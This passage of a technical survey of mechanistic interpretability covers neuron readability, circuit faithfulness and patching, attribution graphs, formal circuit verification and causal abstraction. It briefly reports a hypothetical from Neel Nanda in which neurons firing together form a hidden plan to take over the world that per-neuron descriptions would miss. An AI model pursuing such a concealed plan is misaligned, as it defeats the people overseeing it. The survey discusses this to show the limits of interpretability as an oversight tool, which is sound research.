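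Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that first suggested superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to read. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron comes to detect new patterns by branching out from those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture might look arbitrary to somebody who saw only the end result. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a similar case from the essay, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

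Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated features as the toy model suggests they would when a network is short of neurons. This evidence is limited to image classifiers and relies on his own judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

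### How much the 90% figure shows

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as a single thing.

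The use of poles also affects what the 90% figure shows. In the smallest toy network, the positive pole of h stores only x₁ and the negative pole stores only x₂. Both poles would count as clean, even though h is a clear example of superposition. The 90% figure is therefore evidence about how readable neurons are, and only indirectly about superposition.

According to thezvi, the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four points either way. The larger uncertainty is that both the tools and the standard for success have changed since 2023.

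*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later gave firmer numbers for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This supports concentrating on strong activations, although this is an average, and the loss could rise more on rare inputs.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them by prediction. Given only the description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. This made the test easy, since a description such as "American states" would probably pass for a neuron that fires only on Colorado. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from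 switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent related concepts. So a fact may not be stored in any single neuron, even if each neuron is readable.

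Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of ARC that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

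The dispute about definitions may be partly resolvable, because researchers can judge a description by how well it predicts activations on new inputs, however broad or narrow the concept. Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect description. In the Hindustan Times's account, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither description would reveal the plan, because it would depend on how later parts of the network use the two activations together.

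## Circuits: which parts of a network produce a behaviour

To find out whether the neurons for pointed objects and socks act together, researchers have to follow those neurons' activations through the rest of the network. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as neurons and whose edges carry activations from one component to the next. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

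To test the claim, researchers patch everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with other values, and run the network again. A circuit C is faithful if

f_C(x | rest = α) ≈ f(x)

on the inputs of interest, where f is the whole network and α lists the replacement values. The definition leaves open how to choose α.

### One circuit with three scores

The three-neuron network from the section on sufficient reasons answers "yes" when

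p + q + r − 1.5 > 0, with p = ReLU(x₁), q = ReLU(x₃), r = ReLU(x₂ − x₃).

On switches it computes x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). Suppose somebody proposes the neuron p as the whole circuit, and we compare its answers with the network's on all eight combinations of switches:

| Patching | Values given to q and r | Agreement with the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 62.5% |
| Mean | their averages, ½ and ¼ | 87.5% |
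| Sampled | their values on another input, drawn at random | 81.25% on average |

Zero patching removes everything q and r contribute, including their average total of 0.75. The score is then at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is always "no". Mean patching keeps the average and removes only what varies between inputs. The answer is then "yes" whenever x₁ is on, which is wrong only for (1, 0, 0).

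*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest. In sampled patching, researchers usually choose another input that resembles the original but differs in the detail that determines the answer, rather than drawing one at random.

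### A circuit in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, a task they call indirect object identification. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". The components they analysed were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them.

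The circuit has 26 heads, and the main ones work in three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
3. Name mover heads look back at the names and copy the one they attend to most, which is now "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution along chosen paths with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. In one test of what the heads do, the name movers copied a name into the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

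The whole model scored the right name 3.56 higher on average than the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. With mean patching outside the circuit, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A general problem with faithfulness is that if a network has two separate mechanisms for a task and either one is enough, a circuit containing only one of them will still be perfectly faithful.

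They therefore also tested completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads from the circuit has nearly the same effect as removing it from the whole model. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a search for the worst sets found one for which the results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful, as its preference for the right name was within 0.1 of the whole model's instead of 0.46, but it was much easier to prove incomplete.

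### What the 87% depends on

The figure also depends on how one measures it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable methods. Sampled patching gave lower scores than mean patching. Patching individual edges instead of whole heads gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% for the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

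The percentage also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. The percentages for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. The 87% is therefore an average-case result, and the circuit's score difference on a given sentence can be far above or below the model's.

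Even when we know exactly how a network works, which edges belong to its circuit can depend on the patching method. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from explicit instructions rather than trained. In one of them, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x's, an edge carries only the position of each character. Zero patching destroys this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Sampled patching replaces it with the same information from another input, so the edge can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network because they used sampled patching but were scored against the circuit for zero patching. When scored against the circuit for sampled patching, all three recovered it perfectly.

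A claim that a circuit is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the type of patching used. For GPT-2, a circuit tested with zero patching must both work out that a name should come next and choose between the names. With mean patching, the first step is taken as given, so the circuit needs only the parts that choose between the names.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or neuron can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them may be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons with features before looking for circuits. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's neuron layers using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

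The best substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, at their original values. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature t is a simple sum:

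h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier node s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. If one earlier feature has activation 2 and weight 0.3, another has activation 1 and weight 0.2, and a correction adds 0.2, the total is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. The corrections appear as error nodes with no incoming edges, so a reader of the graph cannot trace the last 0.2 back to the prompt.

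An exact match on one prompt does not guarantee that the two models work the same way. Suppose the original contains a neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes AND, and the substitute has learned 0.8x₁ instead. At (1, 1) the original gives 1 and the substitute gives 0.8, so adding a correction of 0.2 makes the match exact. If x₂ is then set to 0, the original gives 0, but the substitute with the same correction still gives 1. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. They report that the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

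Another limitation is that the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why it moves. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains these patterns in terms of features and adds the explanations to the graphs.

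The graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes, along with 20% of the explained behaviour, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its tools for making such graphs, claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

Later work has reproduced the method outside Anthropic. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports similar results on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation in the outputs they approximate. The graphs' completeness score, the weighted share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, was about 0.95. Their replacement score, the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features, was about 0.8. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate. If 5%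 of the input is unexplained at each of four steps, about 81% remains traceable.

These scores are calculated from the graph, so they measure how much the graph covers, not whether the original model uses the same steps. Interventions are better evidence, particularly with a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group of features with a random group of the same size and the same distribution across layers. If changing the random group had the same effect, the label would not explain that effect.

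### Proving agreement over a region

All of these tests use particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with its network throughout a region of inputs.

The three-neuron network shows why this is harder. At (1, 1, 1), neuron r has activation 0, so the circuit {p, q} with zero patching matches the network exactly. Nearby, the two scores differ by ReLU(x₂ − x₃). If each input can change by up to 0.1, the difference can reach 0.2, at x₂ = 1.1 and x₃ = 0.9. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit fails over the region even though it passes at (1, 1, 1).

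Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees for a tolerance δ:

- **Input robustness:** with fixed patched values, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's for every input in the region.
- **Patching robustness:** on a fixed input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for all patched values that the other components can take as the network's input varies over a region.

A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so the method joins two copies into one network. For input robustness, the whole network and the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier searches for an input at which their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the fixed input, while the whole network receives any input from the region and supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit. Checking both guarantees together requires three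 copies.

To find a circuit, the program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes the test. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using a test on just three sample images. These are their average results for input robustness with zero patching, where filters are pattern detectors that a network applies across an image:

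| Images | Components in the network | Size from sampling | Robust | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

For digits, the paper also gives a total of 31 neurons, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10, which add up to 34. Sampling took less than half a second and produced slightly smaller circuits, but most of them failed somewhere in the region, while the certified circuits are all robust by construction.

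The regions are small, with no pixel changing by more than 0.015, and the tolerance is generous. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct answer can differ from the network's by 2, which changes the odds by a factor of about seven if the other scores stay the same. The results also depend on the criterion. When the correct digit had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. When all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's, only 6% were, and the certified circuits grew to 28 of the 34 neurons. Allowing pixel changes of up to 0.05 instead of 0.01 had a similar effect, with the original criterion requiring about 29 neurons.

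Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching passed the patching robustness test. Certified circuits were about the same size as these and took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. On images of everyday objects, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.1, the certified circuits contained 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly narrowed down where the computation happens.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

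Researchers want small circuits because they should be easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components combined by XOR (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. Here, a circuit is faithful if the XOR of its components is x₂ for every input.

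| Circuit | Kind of minimality | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁, …, v₆} | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it |
| {v₁} | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components |

In the full set, removing v₁ changes the output to 0, but removing v₆ changes nothing. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right. In {v₂, v₄}, the two components combine to x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and neither is enough alone. The paper uses {v₁, …, v₅} as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one component breaks it, so it is also locally minimal.

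Stronger kinds of minimality usually require more checks. For 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about seven checks. Ensuring that a circuit is locally minimal can take a few thousand, because removing one component may make it possible to remove another.

One pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR example, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee is monotonic under two conditions. The patched values must come from a region that includes the input region, and any activations that components can take separately must also be possible together. The second condition is hard to meet. The three-neuron network fails it for inputs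 between 0.95 and 1.05, where q can be 1.05 and r can be 0.1, but not both at once, because q = 1.05 requires a high x₃ and r = 0.1 requires a low one.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to find a smallest circuit, using the same duality as for sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the whole network, and a smallest circuit is a smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. Without monotonicity, this method can return far more components than needed. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output, so the method would return all five, although v₁ alone is enough.

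On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. If monotonicity holds, this search gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the single pass produced a circuit of exactly that size, which is therefore as small as possible.

### From a location to an explanation

A circuit may be small only because the test was easy to pass. In one run, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results, the program removed every neuron and certified the empty circuit. This can also happen with the three-neuron network. If each input stays within 0.05 of 1, the score stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Replacing all three activations with their values on any other input in that region therefore changes the score at (1, 1, 1) by at most 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the empty circuit has patching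 robustness because the score barely varies within the region.

The smallest circuit can also leave out parts whose failure would change the full network's output. In the XOR example, {v₁} gives the right output on every input. But if v₂ got stuck at 0, the network would compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and someone monitoring only v₁ would not notice.

Even a circuit without these problems is only a list of components and connections. Someone who knows which 19 filters are enough to classify a photograph still doesn't know what those filters detect or how they combine. For one picture of a bird, Hadad and colleagues examined a filter that was only in the certified circuit. It responded strongly to the part of the image where a perturbation was concentrated, and they suggest this response may help to stabilise the output. This is a guess about one filter in a small image classifier, and the verifier's proof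 does not cover it.

Wang and colleagues were less certain about their circuit but had a better explanation, because they also proposed an algorithm in which the model finds the repeated name, discards it and outputs the other one. If this is right, the model should struggle when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model preferred "John" to "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have found such examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't explain.

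## Causal abstraction, and whether an explanation is unique

Different algorithms can give the same answers, so even a perfectly faithful circuit would not show that GPT-2 picks the right name by the steps Wang and colleagues proposed. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard because it requires the network and the algorithm to respond the same way when somebody changes their intermediate results.

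### Matching interventions

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe both networks and algorithms as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from the others. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the rules for the rest unchanged.

The definition uses two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into values for all the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

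τ(state of the network under I) = state of the algorithm under ω(I)

On the left, we intervene in the network and then map the result. On the right, we map the intervention and then carry it out in the algorithm. Both must give the same state.

In the most common version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. The map τ computes each variable from its group alone and may ignore any neurons left over.

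### An interchange test

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. We want to know whether a network does the same, and we suspect that certain activations hold S. An interchange intervention is a form of patching that takes the new values from a run on another input. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the test works as follows:

1. In the algorithm, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Putting this value into the run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12, instead of the usual 6.
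2. In the network, we record the suspected activations on the source, put them into the run on the base, and read the output.

| Network's output | A possible reason |
|---|---|
| 12 | The activations hold S, and later layers add c to it |
| 6 | The activations don't affect the output |
| 9 | They hold one of two copies of S, and later layers average the copies |
| 15 | They already hold the whole sum a + b + c |

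If the output is not 12, these activations do not play the role of S. The network may still compute a + b somewhere else, so the result rules out this location for S but not the algorithm itself.

An output of 12 does not show whether the activations hold a + b, b + c or a + c. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total from 6 to 12. Activations that held b + c would give 1 + 11 = 12, and activations that held a + c would give 2 + 10 = 12. The source (4, 6, 10) is a better choice, because the output would then be 13 for a + b, 17 for b + c and 16 for a + c.

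Researchers usually report an average-case measure called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so researchers often test a random sample of pairs.

Interchange tests can detect differences that ordinary inputs never reveal. One network that Geiger and colleagues discuss finds the larger of two positive numbers:

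output = ½·[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)]

Geiger and colleagues abstract the network into an algorithm that checks whether x₁ is at least x₂, then outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if not. The network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input. But suppose both run on the base input (3, 5) with the result of the comparison taken from the source input (7, 1). In the network, this sets the first two neurons to 6 and 0, and the output is ½·(6 + 0 + 8) = 7. The algorithm outputs 3, because x₁ is the larger number in the source input and so the algorithm selects x₁ from the base input. Geiger and colleagues present the abstraction as exact, but it fails their own condition because the two neurons carry the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂ as well as its sign.

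### One network, many explanations

Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds them in a single step. If we treat the first two neurons as the group for S, the network passes every interchange test for the algorithm that starts with a + b. If we group the last two neurons instead, it passes every test for the algorithm that starts with b + c. Both algorithms score 100%, although the network doesn't add the numbers in either order.

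An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two binary inputs.

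They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network on its own, kept the parts that always gave the right answer, and looked for consistent ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Starting from algorithms, they took logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the second, they tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, with some for each formula. In another network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and four of 56 formulas passed.

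One of those 59 circuits has 24 interpretations, which Méloux and colleagues list in full. Its first neuron's activation is highest when both switches are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. With a low threshold, the neuron computes NAND ("not both"). With a higher threshold, it computes NOR ("neither"). Half of the 24 interpretations use NAND for this neuron and half use NOR, so they disagree about what it detects.

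Other differences are trivial. Two of the interpretations differ only in the output gate, and their gates disagree only for a combination of values that never occurs on ordinary inputs. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The search from circuits also skipped the densest networks, so its counts are too low. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect way to locate an algorithm.

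All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to language models. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Searching all of it was impossible, but the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

### A map that does the work itself

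The explanations in the XOR network assign whole neurons to variables. A variable may instead lie along a direction that involves many neurons, as internal features can. Researchers therefore often apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and transform back. For the two-neuron layer with feature directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), φ turns the activations (4, 2) into the feature strengths 3 and 1. Swapping the 3 for a 5 and transforming back gives (6, 4).

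A method called distributed alignment search finds φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs under interchange match the algorithm's. Researchers usually require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

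1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer.
4. The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory but expect it to hold in practice.

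The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. By the second assumption, the activations still identify the whole input, so φ can store S in one coordinate and a code for the input in the others. After the interchange, S is 9 but the code still stands for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ can pair it with any activations that make the later layers output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, φ contains a table of the right answers, so the network doesn't need to compute 9 + 3.

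### Algorithms found in untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. With linear maps, the network matched the expected algorithms much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where it kept the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached a match of more than 80%.

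Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer directly. On a task with two possible answers, its accuracy stayed around 50% for every type of map. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, so a suitable map may exist but be hard to find.

They then tested the Pythia family of language models on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a linear map matched the algorithm well only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model's accuracy did.

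The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. But the experiments on them are arguably more worrying than the theorem. If a model with random weights can pass the test perfectly, passing is not evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

Published explanations of the same model can also conflict, so researchers need some way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams who analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

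One option is to allow only linear maps. This excludes maps that act as lookup tables, but it assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, the test can reject the right algorithm. The results also can't support the linear assumption, since the method already relies on it. Sutter and colleagues feel that the assumption is favoured by how closely the linear maps' scores follow the model's progress in training, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

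Restricting the maps to simple ones does not make an explanation unique. The maps for the three-neuron adder use only sums, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of competing explanations without transforming the activations.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a restriction based on meaning. They define a function m as interpretable to a user if

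τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x,

where h is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the function's terms into the user's. They note that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable h and τ, so here too everything depends on which translations are allowed. A sound translation must keep each word attached to the same objects. "Red" can become "rubrum", its Latin equivalent, but not "unum", which means "one". To apply this rule to a network, somebody must already know which inputs each of its variables applies to.

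### Preferring the simplest explanation

Another option is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, the sums of all 1,000 triples of digits can be given by a table or by an algorithm that performs two additions. The table is a single entity, so it may count as simpler by the first measure, but its description is much longer. By the third measure the two are almost equal, because a very short program can generate the table.

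Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length as the measure of simplicity, instead of by the number of active features, avoided unwanted splitting of features. They still regard the right definition of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

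where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If we measure both terms in bits, an exception that takes ten bits to describe is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable. This discourages patching up a failed explanation. But it compares an explanation only with its close variants, so very different explanations can all pass.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether the network starts with a + b or b + c, because the two are equally simple by any reasonable measure. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Finally, this approach relies on the network's own mechanism being simple by the chosen measure, which ordinary training does not ensure.

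### Testing on new interventions

A good explanation should also predict the results of interventions other than those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues checked this by training the map φ on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with others. Accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. The map had therefore partly memorised its training examples.

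New interventions can also rule out some of the XOR interpretations. The two that differ only in the output gate predict different outputs when both neurons in the second hidden layer have the value 0. No ordinary input produces those values, but an interchange can, by taking one neuron's value from a different input. The network's output then shows which gate is right.

This approach works only if the rival explanations predict different results for some intervention that researchers can carry out. In the XOR network, the perfect matches from the second search had already passed every interchange of a single variable, so only other kinds of intervention, such as changing several variables at once, could still distinguish them. The perfect maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues pass those too, so new tests cannot expose them, although they can expose a map that gradient descent learned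 from limited data.

Testing every input is rarely possible. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of an image of 100 black or white pixels, for which a table of every input would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to check, though it is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to what they write. They suggest checking a few concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but checking only these assumes that the concepts retain everything in the image that matters for the answer.

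One could also require a single explanation to cover several behaviours, a requirement Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field neglects. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per network as they increased the number of logic gates each network was trained to compute from one to four, and no clear change beyond that. This supports the requirement only indirectly, because training on more gates changed the networks themselves.

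### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps an explanation does not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. The definition by Barbiero and colleagues is also relative to a user, so two people can have different explanations of the same function. Their definition compares only inputs and outputs, which may be enough for someone who wants to predict the network's answers.

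Anyone who accepts several explanations assumes that their purpose does not depend on which one is right. The order of addition does not matter for predicting a sum, but other cases are more contentious. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping coordinates can activate dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation would misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still helps people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals. An engineer who wants to steer the model can use a dormant pathway, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves when nobody intervenes.

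## Algorithms read from the weights, and proofs built on them

Thousands of explanations can pass tests that swap activations, as they did for the XOR network. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out an algorithm from the weights in enough detail to calculate what the network should do on every input. Some have then used the algorithm to prove how often the network is right.

### Addition on a circle

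The best-studied example is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this transformer represents numbers as angles.

For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113 and give each number a the angle wa. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles, so numbers with the same remainder have the same angle. The algorithm then has four steps:

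1. The network converts its inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It multiplies these and combines the products into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
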